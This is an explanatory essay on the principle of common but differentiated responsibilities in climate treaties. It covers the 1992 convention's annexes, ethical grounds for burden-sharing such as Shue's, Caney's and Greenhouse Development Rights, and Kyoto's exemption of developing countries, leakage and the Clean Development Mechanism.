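# Common but differentiated responsibilities: the developed and developing country split in climate treaties and in proposals for AI agreements

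## What does the principle say, and how did the 1992 climate convention apply it?

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of international environmental law which holds that all states share a duty to deal with a global problem but owe different amounts of effort. Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, defines each term separately. "Common" refers to risks that affect every country and that every country affects, such as damage to the climate or the ozone layer; Stone would add peace, public health and terrorism. "Differentiated" means that countries should not all contribute equally to reducing those risks, with rich countries ordinarily contributing more than poor ones.

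The principle has had its largest effect in three climate treaties: the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. The 1992 convention applied it by listing the countries that had heavier duties. The Kyoto Protocol kept these lists, which were then dropped in the Paris Agreement. A related argument has begun over artificial intelligence, because companies in only a few states train the most capable models, while any agreement on their risks would concern everyone.

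### A framework treaty and its protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets an aim, general principles and broad obligations, and leaves specific targets to protocols, which are separate treaties negotiated later. The United Nations University's *The climate change convention*, a reprint of the 1992 text with a short history, describes the climate treaty this way. Diplomats took the model from the ozone treaties, in which the Vienna Convention of 1985 set the framework and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added detailed controls. *Thirty years on* (Weinger, 2023), a study based on hundreds of hours of recordings of the climate talks, found that a preparatory group from seventy countries proposed the same approach in September 1990.

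Only a party to the convention, meaning a state that has formally agreed to be bound by it, can join one of its protocols, but no party has to. The United States, for example, joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. This two-step method let governments agree on the aim, and on which countries belonged to which group, before setting binding numbers for what each group had to do.

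The UN General Assembly set up a committee in December 1990 to negotiate the convention, and it held five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992. According to the United Nations, more than 140 states took part. Governments began signing the convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. It had 197 parties by 2019, according to *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019), a handbook for negotiators.

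### From Stockholm to Rio

The idea that one environmental standard may not suit every country is older than the climate talks. Principle 23 of the declaration from the 1972 UN conference on the human environment in Stockholm warned that standards valid for the most advanced countries might be inappropriate for developing ones and carry an "unwarranted social cost". This gave poor countries grounds to ask for lighter rules but put no extra duty on rich ones. The climate convention's preamble repeats the warning almost word for word, as the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* shows.

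By 1991 developing countries wanted money and technology as well as lighter rules. They negotiate at the United Nations as the G77 and China, a bloc that dates from the founding of the UN Conference on Trade and Development in 1964. Weinger traces the bloc's climate demands to its 1970s campaign for a New International Economic Order, which included transfers of money and technology on terms that favoured poor countries. In its paper for the committee, China placed the main responsibility on developed countries, because most current emissions came from them, and argued that energy use in developing countries had to grow. India asked for new money without policy conditions and for technology on non-commercial terms. The bloc was never uniform. Vanuatu, speaking for the small island states, wanted polluters to pay and proposed an insurance scheme for damage from climate change. The oil producers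 formed their own group.

The American paper called on all nations to take part "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". China's paper also mentioned capabilities, but paired them with responsibility for emissions. That pairing became the main point of dispute, and governments handled it differently in the two texts that came out of Rio.

The Rio Declaration is a non-binding statement of principles. Under its Principle 7, states have common but differentiated responsibilities because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation." Developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own, based on "the pressures their societies place on the global environment" and on the technology and money they command.

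The other text, the climate convention, says in Article 3.1 that parties should protect the climate equitably, each in line with its "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The next sentence says that developed countries should "accordingly" take the lead. The article includes capability as a reason for them to go first, but it does not mention pressures or contributions, so readers have to infer what the responsibility is for.

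The Oxford lawyer Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, argues that the two documents differ because governments reviewed the operative terms of a binding treaty more cautiously than those of a declaration. The convention's preamble notes that the largest share of historical and current emissions came from developed countries, but in Rajamani's account the drafters deliberately did not link this fact to responsibility. Governments could therefore sign whether they thought the duty came from past emissions or from present wealth. The International Court of Justice did not read historical emissions into the principle until 2025.

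### The American amendments

The United States also worked to keep the principle from becoming customary international law. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. A principle that nearly every government had written into a treaty might in time become such a rule.

American negotiators therefore pressed for several changes to Article 3. Its opening sentence states that parties "shall be guided" by the principles, which is weaker than requiring parties to apply them. It includes the words "inter alia", Latin for "among other things", so the list need not be complete. It refers to parties rather than states, which confines the principles to members of this treaty. The oddest change is a footnote to the heading of Article 1, which states that titles of articles are there "solely to assist the reader" (United Nations,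 1992). Depledge explains that the footnote was meant to play down the word "principles", which appears in the operative articles only in the heading of Article 3.

The amendments partly succeeded, since states and scholars still disagree, according to Rajamani, on whether the principle is binding as customary international law. But the amendments had little effect on Article 4, where the drafters used "shall" and assigned duties to groups of countries.

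### Duties in three tiers

Article 4.1 requires every party to compile an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, publish programmes for limiting them and for adapting to climate change, cooperate on technology and research, promote the care of forests and other natural stores of carbon, and report on what it has done. These obligations are binding, but parties carry them out "taking into account" their differentiated responsibilities and national priorities, which Depledge reads as giving them considerable room to choose how far to go. Stone is blunter and calls the common duties of the poorer countries nominal, so that the word "common" is somewhat misleading for this treaty.

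Article 4.2 adds duties for the countries listed in Annex I. They must adopt national policies that limit emissions, and report in detail on those policies and their projected results. The article also contains the convention's only emission target, split across two subparagraphs. The first recognises that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help, and the second states the aim of returning to 1990 levels. Together, they mean that Annex I countries should aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

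The European Community, Japan and most other countries had argued for this target and the United States had opposed it, according to the United Nations University. The compromise was a non-binding goal. Annex I countries met it as a group, with emissions in 2000 more than 6% below the 1990 level. This is weak evidence that the article worked because, as Depledge points out, economic collapse in the formerly communist countries caused large emissions declines that offset increases in many of the others.

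Articles 4.3 to 4.5 oblige the richer countries, listed again in Annex II, to pay and to share technology. The terms vary with the purpose:

- For the reports that developing countries must file, Annex II countries owe "new and additional" money to cover the agreed full costs. The phrase reflects a fear that donors would relabel existing development aid.
- For measures under Article 4.1, such as cutting emissions, they owe the "agreed full incremental costs". An incremental cost is the extra expense of the cleaner option. If a coal plant would cost $100 million and a wind farm of equal output $130 million, the incremental cost is $30 million, and the country pays for the rest of its electricity supply itself. Developing countries had wanted "full" costs and donors "agreed" costs, so the negotiators wrote both words.
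- For adapting to climate damage, they need only "assist" with costs, and only in countries that are particularly vulnerable.
- For technology, they must take "all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance its transfer, "as appropriate".

Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend" on how far developed countries carry out theirs on money and technology. The article also requires taking into account that development and ending poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. The phrase "will depend" can be read as a forecast or as a condition. A finance minister in a poor country had good reason to read it as a condition, and because the convention specifies no sum, the two sides could argue indefinitely over whether donors had met that condition.

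### Who was on the lists

Annex I had 36 entries in 1992. Twenty-four were members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of advanced market economies, and one was the European Economic Community. The other eleven were countries moving from communism to a market economy, among them Russia, Ukraine and Poland. Annex II listed only the OECD members and the Community. Later changes, mainly the addition of small European states, brought Annex I to 43 entries by 2019.

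All other countries were treated as developing countries by default and are called non-Annex I parties. The convention does not define "developing country", and Depledge notes that the international system has no definition elsewhere either.

The negotiators could have sorted countries by national income, historical emissions or emissions per head. They chose lists tied to OECD membership and economic transition because these were simple and avoided a judgement on whether a particular country was developed. Rajamani describes the process as self-identification, in which countries placed themselves on the lists and nobody set criteria beforehand. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since states choose to join the OECD.

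Turkey was placed in both annexes because it was an OECD member. It objected that it was at an earlier stage of development than the other listed countries and had lower emissions, both historically and per head. It refused to join the convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to remove it from Annex II.

Some countries outside Annex I also fitted the division badly. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD after 1992 but stayed outside Annex I. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore were comparatively rich, as Stone observes, and had no emission target under the Kyoto Protocol, while Greece and Portugal were comparatively poor and had one. The Central Asian states, which had recently been Soviet republics, counted as developing countries but did not consider themselves developing.

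*Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) quotes another scholar, Gupta, who called the division "amateurish" because it lacked clear criteria. This seems harsh, since the negotiators had only fifteen months to meet a summit deadline. The divide between rich and poor countries was also much sharper in 1992 than it later became, so a crude line did less damage then. The more serious fault was the lack of any rule for graduation, which would move a country into a category with heavier duties once its income or emissions passed some threshold. Article 4.2(f) called for a review of the lists by the end of 1998, but allowed changes only with the approval of the country concerned. Article 4.2(g) let a country volunteer for Annex I duties. A country that grew rich could therefore refuse to be moved, and contested attempts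 to redraw the lists mostly failed.

### Three kinds of differentiation

*Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (Rajamani, 2015) distinguishes three ways a treaty can treat states differently, and the 1992 convention uses all three. States can differ in their central duty (here, cutting emissions), in how and when they must carry out their duties, and in whether they give or receive support.

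| | Annex II countries | Transition countries in Annex I | Non-Annex I countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Adopt policies to limit emissions; aim for 1990 levels by 2000 | Adopt policies to limit emissions, with a similar aim | General programmes only, no target |
| Deadlines and reporting | First report within six months of joining | First report within six months; may measure against a year other than 1990 | First report within three years of joining or of funds becoming available; the least developed countries report when they choose |
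| Support | Must provide money and technology | Need not provide it; may receive technology | May receive money and technology |

Treaties also differentiate less explicitly, through phrases such as "to the extent feasible", which apply to every country but require less of those that can do less.

Many environmental treaties give poorer states longer deadlines or financial help, but far fewer give them a different central duty. The 1992 convention made only a mild distinction, because even Annex I countries had an aim rather than a binding target. Five years later, the Kyoto Protocol sharpened the distinction by setting binding targets for developed countries and none for the rest. Rajamani calls this arrangement unique among environmental agreements.

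Because the annexes governed all three kinds of differentiation, a developing country that moved into Annex I would take on a heavier duty, face stricter reporting and lose its claim to support in a single step. This arrangement was awkward for Turkey. After leaving Annex II, it no longer had to fund other countries, but it could not draw on the climate funds because it was still in Annex I.

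## On what grounds should some states do more than others?

The drafters of the climate convention agreed that developed countries should take the lead, but not on why. Philosophers and campaigners have offered five main reasons: developed countries caused most of the warming, they grew rich in the process, they can best afford to act, they have used more than their share of the atmosphere, and poor countries have a right to escape poverty first. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, a book chapter on fairness between states, reports that climate ethicists have largely converged on causation, benefit and ability to pay as principles.

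All five reasons imply that the United States should do more, since it is rich and has emitted a great deal for a long time. They lead to different conclusions about a country that industrialised late, or one that grew rich without burning much coal. Whether they also apply to AI is a separate question.

In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue separated the question of who should pay to prevent warming from that of how much each country may emit. The answers can differ. For example, a rich country may owe money for a solar plant in a poor one if emissions are cheaper to cut there.

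### The polluter should pay

*Global environment and international inequality* (Shue, 1999) bases its case on the rule, taught to children, that people should clean up their own mess. Shue argues that those who gain an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the advantage. In his view, industrial countries gained such an advantage because their emissions harmed everyone while most of the wealth went to them, so they should carry more of the cost of dealing with warming.

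This goes further than the "polluter pays principle" that the OECD adopted in the 1970s, which in Shue's account only required prices to cover the cost of future pollution. Shue wants payment for past pollution too. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, also uses the phrase to include past pollution, though he rejects much of the argument.

The factual premise is sound for developed countries as a group. They produced 57% of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while three developing regions together produced 28% and the least developed countries produced 0.4%. Rajamani reports that the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2025 that past emissions count, cited these figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel. They do not add up to 100% because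 the court did not quote a share for every region.

Nobody can trace a particular bit of warming to a particular power station, so Caney restates the principle for groups, with polluters jointly owing the cost of the damage they jointly caused, each in proportion to its emissions. He also asks whether the polluter is the driver, the oil company, the state, or even the international bodies that promote growth. Shue treats states as the polluters, and Caney replies that this needs an argument, for instance that a state permitted the emissions on its territory or that there are no reliable figures for smaller polluters.

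Shue considers the defence that poor countries also gained from industrialisation, through medicines and machines they could not have produced so soon. He replies that they paid for nearly all of these, often by going deeply into debt.

Ignorance is a better defence, since the owner of a Victorian coal mill could not have known what carbon dioxide would do. Shue accepts that it would be unfair to punish him, for example by charging him double the damage. But he thinks it fair to charge him for the damage itself, because otherwise people who broke something could expect others to repair it, as if those others were their servants.

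Caney asks why ignorance should excuse someone from punishment but not from a large bill. He thinks Shue considers only the victims, not the people who have to pay. Still, it would be odd to leave the loss with victims who were just as ignorant and gained less.

Both sides can narrow the dispute by choosing a date from which to count emissions. Caney counts from 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report, after which no government could plead ignorance. *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007) uses the same year but notes that the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius described the risk in 1896 and that advisers to President Johnson studied it in the 1960s. Rich countries still bear much of the responsibility when counting starts in 1990. According to the same work, high-income countries had 16% of the world's people and produced 53% of its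 carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2005.

### The beneficiary should pay

Shue argues that people who still benefit from their country's industrialisation should help with its costs, even though many of those who burned the coal are dead and charging their grandchildren can seem unfair. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised.

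Caney points out that this abandons the polluter principle, since it charges people who polluted nothing. He also raises the non-identity problem, which he takes from Derek Parfit. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive. Without the Industrial Revolution, different couples would have met and had different children, so the Belgian born in 1975 would never have existed. On this reasoning, industrialisation did not make her better off than she would otherwise have been, so she owes nothing for it.

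One response is to treat the country as the debtor. Belgium would have existed without factories but would have been poorer, so it did benefit from them. Belgium also did the polluting, which answers the complaint that the polluter is dead. Caney objects that individuals who had no say in the decision still have to pay. He imagines two families, one of which sent a son to Eton several generations ago, and says it would be bizarre to give that family's descendant a worse education now to make the families even.

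The comparison with families is weak, because states do pass on debts. Taxpayers help repay government bonds that were sold before they were born. Caney could reply that those taxpayers also inherited the railways the bonds paid for, but this would bring back the argument from benefit. His objection works better against very old emissions than recent ones, since many of the people who emitted after 1990 are still alive.

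### The able should pay

The ability-to-pay principle avoids these puzzles because it does not depend on what happened in the past. Shue's premise is that when several parties must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. To show why an equal rate can be unfair, he imagines three parties with annual incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 in a place where survival costs $750 a year. If each pays a third, the richest keeps $6,000 and the next keeps $2,000, but the poorest keeps only $600 and cannot survive.

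Critics say that charging the rich at a higher rate discourages people from producing more. Shue replies that people need some incentive to produce, but not an unlimited one, and that the word "normally" allows lower rates where higher ones would seriously reduce effort.

Caney combines ability to pay with a limited polluter-pays principle. Everyone must stay within a fair quota of emissions, and those who have exceeded it since 1990 must compensate others. The most advantaged then cover the emissions of past generations, of people who could not have known the harm, and of polluters who refuse to pay, because nobody else can fairly or practically be made to cover them. The most advantaged must also build institutions that make such refusals less common. Caney thinks the poor should have a larger quota than the rich, but he does not say how large the quotas should be, which is a substantial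 gap.

His scheme, like CBDR, counts both what a party has done and what it can afford. But it places duties on individuals and companies as well as states, and it rejects inherited responsibility for old emissions.

A country that grew rich on clean energy would owe money under this scheme, although it caused little harm. Caney compares such a country to a passer-by who finds a child face down in a puddle and has to help despite not having pushed the child in. The passer-by may resent whoever pushed the child, but that resentment does not justify refusing to help.

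The opposite case is a poor country with high emissions. Caney would excuse it while it is poor and charge it if it later became rich, which is in effect an argument for graduation. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that this asks too little of poor polluters and does not distinguish emissions that are hard to avoid from easily avoided ones. The objection is fair, because poverty is a good reason not to demand expensive cuts but a much weaker reason not to demand cheap ones.

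### An equal share of the atmosphere

In *Global warming in an unequal world*, the Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) started instead from the premise that the atmosphere belongs to everyone, so each person has an equal claim to use it. They were responding to a report by the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, that ranked India as the world's fifth-largest contributor of greenhouse gases. They called the idea that developing countries should share the blame "environmental colonialism".

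Agarwal and Narain's calculation, partly reprinted in ThePrint's *US idea that India and China must share blame for heating earth*, depends on natural sinks, the oceans and vegetation that absorb carbon dioxide. The world emitted 31,100 million tonnes a year, of which sinks absorbed 17,500 million and 13,600 million stayed in the air. The institute divided the 13,600 million among countries in proportion to their total emissions. Agarwal and Narain instead divided the sinks among countries by population, then blamed each country only for what it emitted beyond its share.

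India had 16.2% of the world's people, which entitled it to about 2,800 million tonnes of absorption. It emitted about 1,050 million tonnes, so it had no excess. The United States had 4.7% of the people and a share of about 830 million tonnes, but emitted about 4,550 million. Under the institute's method, India would be responsible for roughly 460 million tonnes of the build-up. Both sides used the same emissions data and disagreed only about who owned the sinks.

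Agarwal and Narain also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like car exhaust, and distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. They proposed a global system of tradeable permits that would let countries emitting less than their share sell the rest.

But their distinction raises a problem for equal shares. If survival emissions deserve priority, a poor person who depends on a coal stove may need a larger share than a rich person who can afford solar panels. Caney makes this objection in his 2005 article, and in *Just Emissions* he concludes that none of the defences of the usual approach to sharing emissions succeeds.

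### The right to develop first

Shue's last principle is a guaranteed minimum. He thinks it unfair to leave anyone without enough for a decent life when others have far more than enough and the total would cover everyone. A climate agreement therefore cannot fairly require people below that minimum to make sacrifices, even for a problem that also threatens them.

Shue also responds to those who deny that rich countries owe poor ones anything. If there is no general duty to help, he argues, poor countries have no duty to help rich ones with warming either, and may put food and clean water first. He compares them to a starving man whose neighbour asks him to stop looking for food and mend a leaking roof, without offering him a meal. This argument should interest even a negotiator who cares only about national interest, because poor countries can refuse to help with warming.

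The right to develop has limits. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), drawing on Shue's work, rejects both the denial of historical responsibility and the idea that countries may develop however they please.

A harder objection is that poor countries contain rich people. A millionaire in Mumbai has no obvious claim to an exemption meant for villagers in Bihar. According to the World Inequality Report's *Global carbon inequality* (2021), the top tenth of emitters worldwide cause close to half of all emissions and the bottom half cause 12%, a gap that only partly follows the divide between rich and poor countries.

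Baer and his colleagues designed Greenhouse Development Rights to meet this objection. The scheme sets a development threshold of $9,000 a year per person, adjusted for local prices, which is half as much again as the income at which they judged the worst effects of poverty to fade. People below the threshold owe nothing, wherever they live. A country's bill then depends on two totals:

- Capacity (C) is all the income that its residents earn above the threshold. Someone who earns $29,000 adds $20,000, and someone who earns $5,000 adds nothing.
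- Responsibility (R) is the country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, minus those that come from consumption below the threshold. The authors assume that, within a country, emissions rise in proportion to income.

The index multiplies responsibility (R) by capacity (C), with a heavier weight on capacity: R^0.4 × C^0.6. Each country pays in proportion to its share of the world total. The authors chose these weights because they thought overcharging a poor country with high emissions was less fair than overcharging a rich one with low emissions. They concede that such choices are partly arbitrary.

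Their figures for 2005 show how much depends on the rule. Each column gives a country's percentage of the world total:

| | Population | Income | Emissions, 1990–2005 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7 | 20.2 | 23.7 | 34.3 |
| European Union | 7.7 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 26.6 |
| China | 20.4 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 7.0 |
| India | 17.0 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Least developed countries | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

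China's share is half as large in the index as in the emissions column, and India's is less than a tenth as large. This is mostly because about 80% of Chinese people and more than 95% of Indians had incomes below the threshold. Incomes in both countries have risen a lot since 2005, so their shares would be larger today under the same formula.

If climate action cost 1% of world output, the average bill for a person above the threshold would be $780 a year in the United States, $372 in the European Union, $142 in China and $51 in India. These are averages. The scheme charges governments and does not require them to collect the money from the rich.

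### One cut shared by three countries

Suppose three invented countries, Arden, Belmar and Corva, must together cut their annual emissions from 1,200 million tonnes to 900 million. Arden industrialised early, Belmar is a newer industrial power and Corva is poor. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone within a country has the same income.

| | Arden | Belmar | Corva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | 100 million | 150 million |
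| Income per person | $45,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Emissions since 1990 (billion tonnes) | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Emissions now (million tonnes a year) | 450 | 600 | 150 |
| **Required cut (million tonnes a year)** | | | |
| Responsibility rule | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Capability rule | 225 | 75 | 0 |
| Per-person rule | 300 | 300 | may rise by 300 |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | 231 | 69 | 0 |

The responsibility rule divides the cut in proportion to emissions since 1990. Arden produced 60% of these, Belmar 30% and Corva 10%. The capability rule divides the cut in proportion to income above $9,000 a person, which totals $1.8 trillion in Arden, $0.6 trillion in Belmar and nothing in Corva. Under the per-person rule, 300 million people share 900 million tonnes, or 3 tonnes each, and every country moves from its present emissions to its allowance. Corva could use its spare allowance or sell it.

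Of the two countries that must cut, Belmar has more at stake, since its cut ranges from 69 million to 300 million tonnes depending on the rule. Arden, the oldest polluter, does best under the responsibility rule if the rule counts emissions only from 1990. If Arden had also emitted 40 billion tonnes before then, and the others nothing, counting all emissions would raise its cut to 240 million tonnes and halve Belmar's to 45 million. The responsibility rule is also hard on Corva, which would have to cut its emissions by 20% while the much richer Belmar cut by 15%.

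Inequality changes the result of the capability rule only a little here. If 5 million people in Corva earned $29,000 and the rest earned about $2,100, the average would still be $3,000, but Corva would now have to cut emissions by 12 million tonnes.

Critics say the per-person rule rewards population growth, and the example supports them. If Corva's population doubled to 300 million, the allowance would fall to 2 tonnes a person, Arden's cut would rise to 350 million tonnes and Belmar's to 400 million. A treaty could prevent this by basing each country's allowance on its population in a fixed year. But Corva's 300 million people would then have 1.5 tonnes each while people in Arden and Belmar kept 3, so the treaty would give up the equal shares that justified the rule.

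## Did exempting developing countries widen participation or narrow it?

The governments that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol kept the 1992 climate convention's list of industrialized countries and gave binding targets only to the countries on it. Defenders of the exemption say it brought almost every country into the treaty, while critics say it drove out the United States, then the world's largest emitter.

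Both sides can be right, because participation can mean joining a treaty, accepting a binding limit on emissions or cutting emissions. India joined the Kyoto Protocol but had no binding limit. Russia accepted a limit well above what it was emitting, so it didn't have to cut its emissions.

### The Berlin Mandate

The parties to the climate convention held their first meeting in Berlin in March and April 1995. The convention had 118 parties by then, according to the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/50/115* (1995). They agreed that the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels was inadequate and opened negotiations on a protocol.

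The parties' decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, appears in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its First Session* (1995). Negotiators were to set numerical limits on emissions for Annex I countries, with deadlines such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. For all other parties, they were to "not introduce any new commitments" and only reaffirm the general duties of Article 4.1, such as reporting emissions.

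Developing countries had refused binding limits, citing developed countries' historical responsibility and their own poverty and limited means, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*. The Berlin Mandate also recorded that their share of world emissions would grow as they developed.

The exemption covered only this round of negotiations, and the US State Department planned to discuss limits for developing countries after Kyoto. But the mandate set no date for that discussion, and a country without a target had little reason to hurry. The Clinton administration accepted these terms against the advice of several members of Congress, who wanted every major emitter included.

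### The Senate's two conditions

The Senate replied on 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, with a resolution named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It passed by 95 votes to 0. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign a climate agreement that did either of two things:

- set new emission limits for Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period; or
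- caused serious harm to the American economy.

The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote.

The first condition left more room for differentiation than its reputation suggests, because the commitments could "limit or reduce" emissions. A developing country might therefore have met it by slowing the growth of its emissions. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Byrd said that fair goals should depend on a country's level of development and that early commitments could be modest. He accepted that human activity was probably changing the climate, but objected that developing countries had received a "free pass" in Berlin.

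The senators who voted unanimously for the resolution included some who wanted a broader agreement and others who wanted none. Hagel thought the science did not show there was a problem to solve. He also opposed emissions trading and feared that a UN body would inspect and fine American companies. John Kerry, a Democrat who supported a treaty, voted for the resolution but warned that some of its sponsors wanted no treaty.

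The second condition was harder to satisfy because nobody had agreed how to measure serious harm. Estimates of job losses cited in the debate included 250,000, 600,000 a year, and 1.25 to 1.5 million. The administration had just abandoned its attempt to produce its own economic model. Limits on developing countries would have eased the fear that factories would move abroad, but would not have stopped American energy prices from rising.

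### What Kyoto covered

Almost every country joined the protocol, but its targets covered only a modest share of emissions. They applied in two commitment periods, 2008 to 2012 and 2013 to 2020.

| | Parties | Countries with binding targets | Share of world emissions under targets | Rough share had the United States taken part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 convention | 198 | None | None | None |
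| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | 192 | 36 | 18% | 32% |
| Kyoto, 2013–2020 | 147 accepted the extension | 37 | 13% | 27% |

The 36 countries exclude Canada, which withdrew, and the United States, which never ratified. The European Commission gives the 18% figure for the protocol as a whole, but it fits the first period better because Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets in the second. The figure for the second period comes from an encyclopedia article, *Kyoto Protocol*. The last column adds an American share of about 14%, roughly its level in 2010. In a 2001 speech printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2001), President George W. Bush put that share at almost 20%.

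American membership would have nearly doubled the protocol's coverage, but about two-thirds of world emissions would still have had no limit. The European Union produced more than 85% of the emissions covered in the second commitment period, according to the environmental group AirClim (2025). The extension did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including Annex I countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries counted towards the number of parties but not towards the share of emissions. The United States had produced about 36% of the Annex I total and Russia about 17%, so once the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. It entered into force in February 2005, after Russia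 ratified.

Annex I members produced roughly two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990. Their share fell below half within twenty years of governments writing the list, and to about a third by the early 2020s. The Senate's critics of the exemption were right about this shift and, if anything, underestimated its speed. Hagel warned in 1997 that China would become the largest emitter by 2015, and it overtook the United States in about 2006.

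The UNFCCC provisionally reported that emissions in countries with Kyoto targets fell by 22.6% between 1990 and 2012, far more than the 5% they had promised. But the largest declines came from the collapse of the communist economies, before countries negotiated the protocol. Russia alone had an estimated surplus of 3.1 billion tonnes of allowances, which other countries could buy instead of cutting their own emissions. Meanwhile, world emissions rose by 32% between 1990 and 2010. A 5% cut by every Annex I country would have reduced the 1990 world total by only about 3%.

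### Credits from exempt countries

Exempt countries could still take part through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which paid for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. Suppose a company builds a wind farm in India, and a coal plant would otherwise have supplied the power and emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The wind farm earns 100,000 credits a year, one for each tonne avoided. A German buyer can use them to cover 100,000 tonnes of emissions above its own limit.

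When a buyer uses CDM credits instead of cutting its own emissions, world emissions are the same, but the cut costs less. The CDM was therefore mainly a way to make Annex I targets cheaper to meet, and even a perfect project added nothing to the total cut those targets required. The CDM did give developing countries money, technology and experience in measuring emissions, but it also gave them a reason to stay exempt, because a country with a target could no longer host CDM projects.

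Nobody can observe whether the company would have built a coal plant without the credits. If it would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits represent no cut in emissions, and the German buyer's extra 100,000 tonnes are a net increase. Both buyer and seller gain from describing the alternative as dirtier than it would have been, so accurate crediting depends on the officials who check the claim.

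The checks on Clean Development Mechanism projects appear to have been poor. In *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, Cames and colleagues (2016) judged that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver real emissions cuts of the size claimed, and that only 2% were highly likely to. They assessed types of project, based on their economics and the rules for calculating credits, so the figures do not show what would have happened at each site without the credits.

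Calel, Colmer, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*. They looked for Indian wind farms that received credits even though less profitable wind farms had been built without credits. At least 52% of the credits they studied went to projects that would very probably have been built anyway. The method identifies only the obvious cases, so the true share could be higher. Some CDM projects did cut emissions, but the credits are poor evidence that the exemption widened participation in cutting emissions.

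### Leakage

Emission leakage occurs when a limit in one country causes emissions to rise in another. A steelmaker facing a carbon price may lose customers to a foreign rival or move its plant abroad. Lower demand for oil in countries with limits can also reduce the world price, so other countries burn more. If a policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and raises them by 15 tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 15%.

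Wendell Ford, a Democrat from Kentucky, told the Senate in 1997 that developing countries would make up every tonne of the American cut "and then some". That implies leakage above 100%, which would have meant the treaty made warming worse. Hagel cited a draft report for the Department of Energy, which concluded that limits on six industries would mostly move output and emissions to other countries. But those industries, which included steel, aluminium and cement, use a lot of energy and sell goods that are easy to trade. Emissions from power stations and cars cannot shift abroad so easily.

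Economic models gave much lower figures. The IPCC's 2007 assessment reported estimates of 5% to 20% for action under Kyoto, and called them very uncertain. Using data on actual trade, however, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) estimated in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* that Kyoto targets reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% on average but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which also counts emissions from making the goods it imports. This suggests that imports offset most of the domestic cut.

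Their result is hard to separate from the boom in Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, although they used statistical methods meant to isolate Kyoto's effect. Not all growth in Chinese emissions was leakage, since China built most of its power stations and cities for its own people. Leakage probably cancelled some of Kyoto's cuts, but the evidence is too weak to say whether it cancelled most of them.

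### Did the exemption keep the United States out?

In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (13 March 2001), Bush's first reason for opposing Kyoto was that it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India. He also said it would seriously harm the American economy, and he cited the Senate's vote. The United States had accepted some differentiation when it joined the 1992 convention, which gave it heavier duties than developing countries. But the convention set no binding limits. Kyoto introduced them and exempted developing countries from them, so comparing the two agreements cannot show which change the Senate minded more.

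In *Why the United States did not become a party*, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) asked 26 negotiators and observers from Germany, Norway and the United States why diplomats wrote a treaty that the Senate had rejected in advance. The study starts from the theory of two-level games, in which a negotiator has to satisfy both foreign governments and a legislature at home. Tight constraints at home can help the negotiator, because other governments may make concessions to get a deal past the legislature, but those governments may also suspect a bluff.

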